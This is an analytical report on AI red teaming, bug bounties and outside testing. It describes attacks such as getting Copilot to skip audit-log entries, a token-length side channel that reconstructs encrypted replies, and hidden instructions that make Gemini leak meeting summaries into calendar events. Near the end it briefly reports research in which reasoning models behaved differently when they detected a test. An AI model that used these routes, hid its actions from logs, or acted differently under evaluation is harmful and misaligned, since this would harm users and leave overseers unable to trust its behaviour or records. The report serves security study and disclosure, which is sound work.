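Companies use audit logs to find out who opened a file, for example after an employee leaves for a competitor. Microsoft 365 Copilot normally adds an entry to the log when it reads a file for someone. In July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes left out the entry, and that a user could get it to do so just by asking. The researcher found the flaw by accident while testing a product that relied on the log.

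Microsoft's 2026 Transparency Report almost certainly describes the same flaw, but it doesn't name the researchers. The table shows Microsoft's account alongside Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

| | Microsoft | Pistachio |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen | An attacker could use Copilot to open files without an entry in the audit log | Any user could do this, and it also happened by accident |
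| Effect on customers | Analysed over 90 million security logs and found no evidence of harm or confirmed exploitation | The log was plausibly incomplete for any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 |
| Whether the flaw was new | A "novel" issue | Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had disclosed it a year earlier |
| Telling customers | Described the flaw in its 2026 report | Microsoft said in August 2025 that it had no plans to disclose it |

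Both accounts of the damage can be true, because Microsoft was looking for attackers while Pistachio was worried about missing entries. A hospital that must show who opened a patient's record has a problem if the entry is missing, even if a doctor opened the record for a good reason.

Microsoft could investigate because a second, more detailed logging system had captured the activity. It searched 90 million logs, but that figure doesn't show how likely Microsoft was to recognise misuse. A dishonest employee who asks Copilot to summarise a file they are allowed to read looks much like an honest one. Outsiders can't check the search, and Microsoft said only that it found no *confirmed* exploitation, which doesn't rule out cases it couldn't classify.

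Pistachio has the better evidence on whether the flaw was new, since it names Bargury as the person who disclosed it earlier and says he discussed it in a talk. If Bargury described the same flaw, Microsoft took about a year to fix it. Counting from Pistachio's report on 4 July, Microsoft took about six weeks to fix it fully, on 17 August.

Pistachio, which sells security products, was also unhappy with how Microsoft handled the report. Copilot's behaviour changed while Microsoft's tracking page still gave the status as "reproducing". Microsoft rated the flaw important rather than critical, and told the researcher that it would therefore not issue a CVE, the identifier under which a flaw enters the public catalogue. Any count of Copilot's flaws based on that catalogue will omit this one. Pistachio concedes that the decision followed Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy.

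The lapse may not have been isolated, as Datadog Security Labs found a separate logging gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some administrative changes produced no log entry, even though Microsoft's documentation lists them as logged.

### The token-length side channel

An older case involved an assistant's network traffic rather than what it said or did. In 2024, *What Was Your Prompt?*, by Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, showed that someone watching encrypted traffic could work out part of what an assistant was telling its user. They called the weakness a token-length side channel. A side channel is a leak through a by-product of how a system works, such as its timing or the size of its messages.

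Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many assistants sent each token to the user as soon as the model produced it. Encryption hid the text but not the length of each token. Researchers recorded the sequence of lengths and trained a language model to guess the text that fitted it. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the responses and identified the topic of 55%. Assistants from Microsoft and OpenAI were among those with the weakness.

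The attacker had to be able to watch the network traffic, for example from the same wireless connection, so the attack was harder to use on a large scale than a hostile email. But a user asking about an illness or a legal problem could be harmed even if someone learned only the topic. A provider can remove most of the signal by adding random padding to each message or sending tokens in groups, though this uses more bandwidth or slows the response. The published experiments showed that the attack was possible but did not show that anyone had used it on customers.

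A red team could have sent these assistants thousands of hostile prompts without noticing the leak, because the replies were normal. To find it, testers would have had to examine the traffic between the service and the user.

### Google's assistants and agents in 2026

In January 2026, the security firm Miggo disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini. Hidden instructions could make the assistant create a calendar event containing summaries of the user's private meetings. In some companies' configurations, the attacker could see that event (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The instructions were dangerous only because Gemini had permission to use the calendar. They looked harmless on their own, which helped them get past Google's detection. Google confirmed the findings and mitigated the flaw.

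Google had good reason to expect trouble, because the best calendar attack still nearly always worked on Gemini 2.5 in tests by Shi and colleagues. Those tests left out the product's other protections, which Google may have believed would be enough. Miggo showed that these protections failed to block at least one route of attack.

Other reports from 2026 concern the boundaries between customers or between agents. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration*, by the security firm Tenable, describes a flaw in the version of Gemini built into BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Weaknesses in how Gemini ran tools and preserved sessions in shared workspaces could have exposed one customer's data to another. Tenable rated the severity high. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports that researchers needed only one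 edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's platform, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

In an earlier case, a repair took months because the provider had to change the design. In June 2025, Noma Security reported GeminiJack, a flaw that exposed corporate data through Gemini Enterprise, and it had worked with Google to resolve it by November, according to SC Media. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* dates Google's confirmation of the report to August. Google separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise so that the two no longer share model-driven workflows. This change should protect against more than one version of the attack.

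Unlike the other cases, two flaws in Google's Vertex AI software, published in February 2026, have public lists of affected versions. One flaw could have let an attacker run code in other customers' systems because the software gave its storage locations predictable names. Google Cloud lists the affected versions as 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0. The other flaw could run an attacker's code in a developer's notebook. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2472* (2026) gives its range as 1.98.0 up to, but not including, 1.131.0, and records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw that February. Whoever found them, the version numbers show roughly when each flaw entered the software and that it survived many later releases. Hosted assistants have no such public version history, so it is much harder to tell when a flaw appeared in one.

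### What a later flaw says about earlier testing

Suppose a provider releases the email assistant in the spring and adds images in the summer, and an outsider finds in the autumn that the assistant leaks data through images. The original red team couldn't have found the flaw because it didn't exist when they tested the assistant. The fault may lie with the team that approved the change without new tests.

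The provider may also have known about the flaw and released the product anyway. Perhaps the red team reported it, and the product team judged the remaining protections good enough. That might be a bad decision, but the mistake would be in judging the risk rather than in testing, and outsiders cannot tell which of the two happened.

Or the technique may not have existed yet. Testers can fairly be blamed for not trying an obvious variation on an old attack, but not for failing to use one that nobody had thought of. The table shows how far public evidence settles these questions for the main cases.

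| Case | Had the product changed? | Did the company know and accept the flaw? | Was the technique new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Unknown | It knew the general risk; no evidence that it accepted this flaw | Partly; the route past the defences was new, but a similar leak dated from 2024 |
| Audit-log gap | Unknown for the original release | Someone had reportedly disclosed it a year before the fix; the reason for the delay is unknown | No; it took only an ordinary request |
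| Token-length side channel | Probably irrelevant; the leak came from the basic way of sending replies | No evidence either way | Yes for AI assistants, though researchers already knew that message lengths can leak information |
| Gemini calendar flaw | Unknown | It had measured a similar weakness in the model; whether it knew this route is unknown | No, in its general form |

EchoLeak is fairly strong evidence of a gap in testing. Microsoft knew about this kind of attack, had built three defences against it and had fixed a related flaw the previous year. A thorough test would have included trying to bypass those defences in combination, as Aim Security did. Still, Aim Security may have been more inventive than a competent red team could be expected to be, and Microsoft might have found and closed other routes before outsiders learned of them.

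The audit-log gap looks like a different failure. If Bargury disclosed it in 2024, then by July 2025 Microsoft had either not acted on the report or not recognised the gap as a flaw. It is also not obvious that an AI red team should have caught it, since checking that every file access produces a log entry is ordinary quality testing.

The side channel is the most excusable flaw to have missed, because researchers had to combine an old observation about encrypted traffic with a language model good enough to guess the text. But since the attack was published, any provider that sends replies one token at a time has been able to test for it.

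Google's own risk assessment would show why the Gemini flaw reached a released product. If it lists calendar data as an attack route and explains why the company expected its safeguards to hold, Google's testers did their job and the company misjudged the safeguards. If it doesn't mention calendars, Google failed to apply a result from its own laboratory.

### How AI bug bounties work

Companies pay for many of these reports through bug bounties. A company publishes a list of the products and kinds of flaw that qualify, along with rules for what researchers may do. The researcher reports a flaw privately and normally keeps it secret until the company has fixed it. The payment depends on how severe the company judges the flaw to be. Microsoft's terms include a legal safe harbour for researchers who follow the rules.

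Microsoft's AI bounties largely follow its bug bar, but what the company pays for also changes over time. According to Microsoft, its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026, offered $250 to $30,000 per report, and was open only to participants in Zero Day Quest, a live hacking event. In the preceding research challenge, from August to October 2025, the company multiplied the awards for flaws in chosen scenarios in Azure, Copilot and other products (Microsoft, 2025).

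Google previously handled reports about AI under its abuse programme. In 2025, it created a separate bounty programme for AI to make the scope and rewards clearer. It also added rewards for flaws in Chrome's AI features.

Amazon accepts reports of AI flaws through its public bounty and has added a private programme for Nova and other selected models and applications, aimed at professional researchers and universities. Amazon chooses who takes part in the private programme, so it keeps some influence over who tests its models, as CyberScoop points out. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered no public bounty when it announced a programme for reporting vulnerabilities, although people who submitted flaws could become eligible for an invitation-only project, according to The Stack.

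The table gives the companies' figures. Some cover only AI and others cover everything the company sells.

| Company | What the figure covers | Reports | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | All bounties, July 2025 to June 2026 | 2,531 eligible | Over $20 million |
| Microsoft | Zero Day Quest 2026 | 700 submitted, more than 80 high-impact cloud and AI flaws | $2.3 million |
| Google | All bounties, 2025 | Total not given; over 700 researchers paid | Over $17 million |
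| Google | AI hacking event in Tokyo, April 2025 | More than 70 submitted | Over $400,000 |
| Google | First year of AI bounties, to late 2024 | More than 140 submitted | Over $50,000 |
| Amazon | AI findings in the public bounty | More than 30 validated | Over $55,000 |

The overall Microsoft figures come from eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, and the Zero Day Quest figures come from SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest*. Google's figures come from its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* and its earlier post on AI bounties. Amazon says it addressed all of its validated findings, and its figures work out to about $1,800 per finding.

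Amazon counts only findings it has validated, whereas Google counts every report researchers submitted. Google's rate was one change for every six reports, which it says was similar across its other bounties. At that rate, its first year of AI reports would have produced about 23 changes, fewer than Amazon's 30 findings.

### Microsoft's 11,000 submissions

According to Microsoft's Transparency Report, the Microsoft Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. It is unclear whether all the submissions concerned AI.

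The center handles flaws in all Microsoft products, and the report doesn't describe the 11,000 as AI submissions, which suggests that the figure covers all products. But the report lists the most frequent subjects of "these submissions" as malicious use, weapons risks and command injection, and it would be strange for weapons risks to rank so high if the list included every reported flaw in Windows. "These submissions" might refer only to the 600 cases, though, and then the list would make sense whether the 11,000 covers all products or only AI.

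The share that became full cases depends on how many of the 11,000 concerned AI. It is about 5% if all of them did, but would be 30% if only a hypothetical 2,000 did. Microsoft could easily clarify the number.

Not all of the 600 cases are flaws. Microsoft's breakdown of cases by impact classifies 28% as not a vulnerability and 7.4% as not a safety harm, and staff couldn't reproduce another 4.5%. If the breakdown covers these 600 cases, about 360 remain. Among the rest, the largest group is information disclosure, at 21.3% of all cases, followed by harm derived from AI, at 13%. Microsoft warns that the data is noisy and should be read as a guide to trends. The center also investigates problems that Microsoft discovers itself, so outsiders may not have reported all 600 cases.

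### Why none of these figures is a miss rate

A miss rate for testing before release would be

miss rate = flaws that testing missed ÷ all flaws present at release.

Suppose the red team found 40 exploitable flaws in the email assistant, and over the next year outsiders found ten more that had been there from the start. The miss rate is then at least 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If another 30 flaws remained undiscovered, it would be 40 ÷ 80, or 50%.

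Bug bounty figures could show at most how many flaws outsiders found, and they don't separate flaws that were present at release from flaws introduced by later updates. Companies don't publish how many flaws they found internally before release, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. Without the internal count, outsiders can't calculate even the minimum share of flaws that testing before release missed.

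Payments also depend heavily on how hard people look and what they expect to earn, not only on how flawed the products are. Google paid about $360 per AI report in the first year of its programme and about $5,700 per report at the Tokyo event, where it had invited skilled people to concentrate on its products for a short time. Microsoft's payments rose from $17 million to more than $20 million in a year when the number of researchers it paid grew from 344 to 562. eSecurity Planet attributes the increase to wider eligibility, which now includes other companies' code, and to a sharp rise in reports produced with AI.

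Vulnerability counts are also an unreliable measure of security. Microsoft (2026) reported that its own staff had found a larger share than usual of the flaws in its May 2026 security update, many of them with a new AI scanning system. The share rose because Microsoft was searching harder, and would have risen even if the software were just as secure as before. The public catalogue also omits some flaws by design, as the audit-log gap shows. A low count for one provider may therefore reflect secure products, few researchers, small rewards or a restrictive disclosure policy.

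### Data that would give one

The most direct method is to plant flaws and count how many the testers find. Microsoft (2026) did this with MDASH, its system for finding flaws in ordinary code, and reports that it found all 21 vulnerabilities that staff had planted in a private test driver, with no false alarms. MDASH also found 96% of five years' worth of confirmed flaws in one Windows component and all of those in another.

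These figures give a miss rate of 0% for the 21 planted flaws and 4% for the older ones in the first component. But a system that missed 13% of flaws like the planted ones would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 21. The planted flaws may also have been easier to find than real ones, and the older cases include only flaws that somebody had already found.

A provider could test its AI red team in the same way. Engineers could secretly weaken one filter in a build of the email assistant, give one tool too much access, remove an approval step and make a dozen subtler changes, then count how many of these flaws the team reported. This would measure how well the team finds the kinds of flaw the engineers thought to plant, but would provide little information about techniques nobody has invented yet.

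Another method is to have two teams test the same build without talking to each other. If they work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find,

estimated total = flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B ÷ flaws found by both.

Suppose team A finds 20 flaws and team B finds 15, with ten in common. The estimated total is 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain, and team A missed about a third. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so both teams tend to find the same ones. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Teams with different backgrounds, such as an internal red team and a group of bounty hunters, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

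The cheapest step would be for the provider to trace each serious flaw that outsiders report, checking whether it was in the build the testers saw, whether the threat model listed it, whether anyone tested for it and whether someone decided to accept it. The provider could then publish the totals for each year's releases over a fixed period, such as 24 months, beside the number of flaws its own testers found before launch. Outsiders would learn the minimum miss rate, and the provider would learn whether to spend on better testers, quicker retesting after updates or stricter release decisions.

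## What outside testers, interviews and literature reviews add

A provider can have a second team from outside the company attack a build. Microsoft and Amazon have worked with testing firms, and in May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with government testers in the United States and Britain. Outsiders bring different skills and don't share the developers' assumptions, so they may find flaws that an internal team would miss. How much this should reassure customers depends on what the outsiders tested and how much of their findings became public.

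### Testing firms

Microsoft says in its 2026 Transparency Report that it worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming over the previous year. It also worked with eight "firms and government research institutes" that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It doesn't name any of the 18, list the products they tested or describe what they found.

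The number of partners is a poor measure of coverage, because one firm might have spent months on a new model while another spent a week on a single feature. Even if each of the ten general firms had tested ten products, together they would have covered only about 4% of the generative AI cases that Microsoft reviews in a year. The eight specialists may also include the government institutes that Microsoft has separate agreements with.

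Microsoft gives more detail about Copilot Health, which answers health questions using people's medical records and data from wearable devices. Members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries evaluated its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety before Microsoft released it to some American users in May 2026. A clinician may notice a dangerous answer that a security engineer would accept. But Microsoft doesn't say how many such answers the clinicians found, or whether any of them were its own employees.

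Microsoft was most open about a public competition, the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge. More than 800 people submitted over 200,000 attack prompts against a simulated email client with an AI assistant, and Microsoft released the prompts for other researchers to study. Few internal teams could write so many attacks by hand. However, because the client was simulated, the results don't show how well any product on sale would have resisted the attacks.

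*Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development* (Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues), published by Amazon, describes how Amazon and Red Hat's Chatterbox Labs tested the Nova 2 models during development. A joint team tested each version, including early ones, with Chatterbox's software running inside Amazon's network. Outside testers often receive a model only when it is almost finished, which leaves little time to change it.

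Chatterbox kept its test prompts secret from everyone at Amazon, even the Amazon staff on the joint team. The people training the models received only general findings, such as overall scores and descriptions of the jailbreak techniques. The secrecy is a strength because developers who see the exact prompts can train a model to refuse them without making it much safer. The arrangement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the developers still knew which techniques to concentrate on.

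The joint team found that safety did not improve steadily with training. One intermediate version resisted attacks slightly better than a later one, partly because the developers also had to stop the models from refusing harmless requests. The two latest versions had similar average attack success rates but different weaknesses. Combining attack techniques also exposed failures that no single technique had.

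These findings suggest that a provider should repeat its tests on the version it plans to release. They also show, as Google's Gemini tests did, that an average can hide a weakness to one technique.

Dupuy and colleagues report no absolute success rates, so customers can't use their work to judge how safe Nova 2 is. They say the models improved on separate internal tests, but acknowledge that other work contributed. Staff of the company that built the models wrote the account with staff of the company that sells the testing software.

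Amazon has also worked with ActiveFence, a safety firm now called Alice, and with Nemesys and METR, the outside reviewers for its frontier-risk evaluations.

Auditors provide another kind of outside check. Microsoft products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the Foundry platform are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such an audit can establish that a company has a process for handling risks and follows it, which customers can't easily check themselves. It doesn't test whether an attacker can break the product, so an email assistant could meet the standard and still leak mail.

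### The External Red Team Alliance

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft's AI Red Team announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that many of the most serious failures require expertise in a subject, language or region that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own", and that outside expertise is now essential in many cases.

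This admission is notable because the team already includes specialists in bioweapons and social psychology. It also fits the team's uncertainty about whether safety training in English protects users of languages with little training text. A tester who doesn't speak a language can translate a prompt into it, but may not recognise an insult or a local rumour in the reply.

EXTRA has two parts. In the first, Microsoft has given unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents, so the labs don't have to produce anything particular in return. Some of them study how people could attack or misuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. In the second, Microsoft is building a network of researchers and regional specialists who can take part in red teaming directly.

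Because the funding comes as gifts, the labs keep their independence, but Microsoft has no guarantee that they will test its products. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000 to support its existing research on the long-term effects of highly capable AI. If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000, about 2% of what Microsoft paid bug bounty hunters in a year. A $25,000 gift might pay for some experiments or part of a student's time, but not for a sustained testing programme.

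The second part could do more to fill the gaps that Microsoft describes, because its members would work on actual operations. Its value will depend on how many specialists Microsoft recruits and whether they see products early enough to change them.

The table summarises what is public about these arrangements.

| Testers | Subject of the work | Timing | Published results | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
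| Microsoft's ten general firms | Unnamed AI products | Year before the 2026 report | None in the report | Not stated; presumably Microsoft |
| Microsoft's eight specialists | Severe risks, including weapons | Year before the 2026 report | None in the report | Not stated |
| Chatterbox Labs | Amazon's Nova 2 models | During development | General findings, without absolute success rates | Not stated |
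| EXTRA's university labs | Their own research | Gifts announced in July 2026 | Up to each lab | Microsoft |

### Government agreements

In May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, and with Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the work includes testing Microsoft's frontier models, assessing their safeguards and reducing risks to national security and public safety.

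Governments have knowledge that a company can't buy. If a model answers a question about a nerve agent, a company's chemist can check whether the answer is correct, but a government specialist may also know whether it would solve a problem that has held back a real weapons programme.

The American agreement also covers better methods for adversarial testing, including shared datasets and procedures that other testers can repeat. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft also has research agreements with the governments of Australia and Singapore. It will study emotional dependence on chatbots and excessive trust in them with Australia. Its subjects with Singapore include the security of agents and safety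 in Southeast Asian languages.

ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Google and xAI also agreed to let the American and British institutes test their models before release. It doesn't mention Amazon. The British institute's own announcement covers only Microsoft, so the evidence that Google and xAI have agreements with that institute is weaker.

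Microsoft promises to "share what we learn" from the partnerships, but its announcement doesn't commit it to publishing the results for any particular model or mention any power to delay a release. If a government tester found a serious problem a week before launch, Microsoft's executives would apparently still decide whether to release the model. Their existing commitment to pause when they can't reduce a risk enough would give the finding some weight, but they would also judge whether the risk was low enough.

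The announcement also doesn't specify when the tests take place. Microsoft put its general-purpose model MAI-Thinking-1 into public preview in August 2026, three months after announcing the agreements. Its Transparency Report describes an earlier private preview for selected customers but no government test of the model. A government may still have tested it, since Microsoft might have reasons not to discuss such a test.

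Microsoft and the institutes have good reasons to keep some results secret, especially those about weapons. But they could safely publish which models the institutes tested, whether the tests were finished before release, and whether any serious findings were still unresolved then.

Government testers, like all red teams, also face the problem that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Microsoft's Transparency Report describes research in which reasoning models did this, complying more often with harmful requests that the prompt presented as hypothetical. An artificial-looking test could therefore make a model seem more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use, while other signs of a test might make it seem safer.

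### Microsoft's call for mandatory tests

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a law requiring government testing of the most advanced models. In *AI safety can't wait*, Smith (2026) argued that technology was advancing faster than society's ability to keep people safe. The accompanying white paper, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), proposes three levels of testing: by the developer, by qualified outsiders, and by governments for the most serious risks. Outside scrutiny would increase with the risk, and models at the "true frontier" would need a government test before release.

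Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that Microsoft wants the US government to be able to halt the release of a model it considers too dangerous. Microsoft president Brad Smith hopes Congress will pass such a law in the first half of 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he compared the proposed testing system to drug approval and urged the government to hire more AI safety experts to run the tests.

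The proposal goes much further than the current American arrangements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed a joint commitment in September 2026 that includes independent audits. Google was among them, but Microsoft and Amazon were not. The commitment is voluntary, and Smith argues that self-regulation rarely keeps the public's trust as a technology becomes more dangerous.

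Microsoft would have to submit its own most advanced models to these tests, which makes the proposal more credible. The company could also benefit, because a large firm can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor. Microsoft partly addresses this by limiting the tests to frontier models and leaving out open-weight models, so that smaller developers don't face rules they can't meet. But testing before release would be especially valuable for a powerful open-weight model, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

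For customers of hosted products, the main limitation is that the tests would apply to models. A government could test the model behind Copilot thoroughly and still miss EchoLeak and the audit-log gap, because neither flaw lay in the model alone. The white paper covers agents, but mainly through controls such as separate identities, limited permissions and an external way to stop an agent. The provider would still be responsible for testing whether those controls worked in its email assistant.

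### Interviews and literature reviews

Interviews can reveal how testers work and what gets in their way, which companies seldom describe in their own reports. An early example is *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), the survey in which most of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right security tools. Microsoft researchers interviewed developers and security staff, who most often named data poisoning as the attack that would do them the greatest harm.

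The study is useful history because it shows that Microsoft's early concern about poisoning was common in industry. It reveals little about red teaming today, since the interviews took place before companies put language models into most of their products.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed public examples of red teaming and the research literature to ask whether the practice was a "silver bullet" or "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They found that exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had and what happened to the results, and that the purpose of the exercises was often vague.

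They concluded that red teaming could be valuable and that companies might be using it effectively in private. But they objected to presenting it as an answer to every risk, which they thought came close to security theatre. They also listed questions for organisers to answer before and after an exercise, such as what they want to find out and whom they will tell.

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who attack language models. The researchers identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques, and described the work as a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits that depends heavily on cooperation. If red teaming is largely a manual craft, two competent teams could easily find different flaws in the same product. But the paper first appeared in 2023, so its emphasis on manual work predates much of the automation that providers now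 use.

In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms Caused by LLM-Based Systems*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate products built on language models, and asked about public tools for measuring harms such as stereotyping. The practitioners often couldn't use these tools, because some didn't measure what they needed to know and practical or institutional obstacles kept them from using others that were useful. A provider may therefore have good reasons to build its own tests, although this makes its results harder to compare with anyone else's.

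A dozen interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Even with a random sample, a problem that affects one practitioner in ten has about a 28% chance of affecting none of 12 interviewees. Interviewees may also avoid criticising their employers. None of these studies counts the flaws that a provider's team found or missed, so they are better evidence about working conditions than about results.

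### How well the providers answer the critics

The criticism that red teaming's scope was vague was fair in 2024, but providers have since answered much of it. Microsoft has published how it records attacks, rates flaws and plans tests of frontier models. Google has published its definition of red teaming, its six types of attack and its rules for testers. These documents explain what the teams generally look for, but not what a team did to test a particular product, such as Copilot Cowork.

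Progress on common reporting has been slower. The Hiroshima AI Process, the international scheme under which Microsoft has reported voluntarily, released a second version of its reporting framework in May 2026, which covers agents. More than 50 organisations have pledged to use it. Microsoft also supports MLCommons, an industry and research consortium whose jailbreak benchmark measures how much a system's safety declines under attack. Microsoft is developing a jailbreak severity scale with Anthropic, Amazon and Google that could also make individual findings easier to compare.

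This should help customers compare companies, but a company can fully describe its process under a voluntary framework without disclosing how many serious flaws it left unfixed. A shared benchmark also has the same weakness as any fixed set of attacks.

The conflict of interest is harder to remove. A provider usually chooses its testers, decides what they can see and controls what becomes public. A testing firm that hopes for another contract may hesitate to embarrass its client. Its findings may still be correct, and Amazon did publish a finding that Nova Premier answered most of the questions it should have refused. But customers should be cautious when a provider reports only that outsiders took part.

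Microsoft has responded with unrestricted gifts, government agreements and, most recently, a proposal for compulsory tests. Of these, only compulsory tests would let an outsider stop a release. A provider could take a simpler step without waiting for Congress. It could promise, before a test begins, to publish the tester's own summary whatever the findings, with details of unfixed flaws removed.

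Majumdar and colleagues also criticise AI red teaming for focusing on models and neglecting the systems and people around them. This criticism applies less to Microsoft's and Google's internal teams, which already test whole products as well as models.

The criticism applies better to outside testing. Chatterbox tested models, the government agreements concentrate on frontier models, and Microsoft's proposed law would do the same. Internal teams therefore do most of the known work on finished products before release, and outsiders can see very little of it. Bounty hunters also attack finished products, but they normally can't start until customers are using them.
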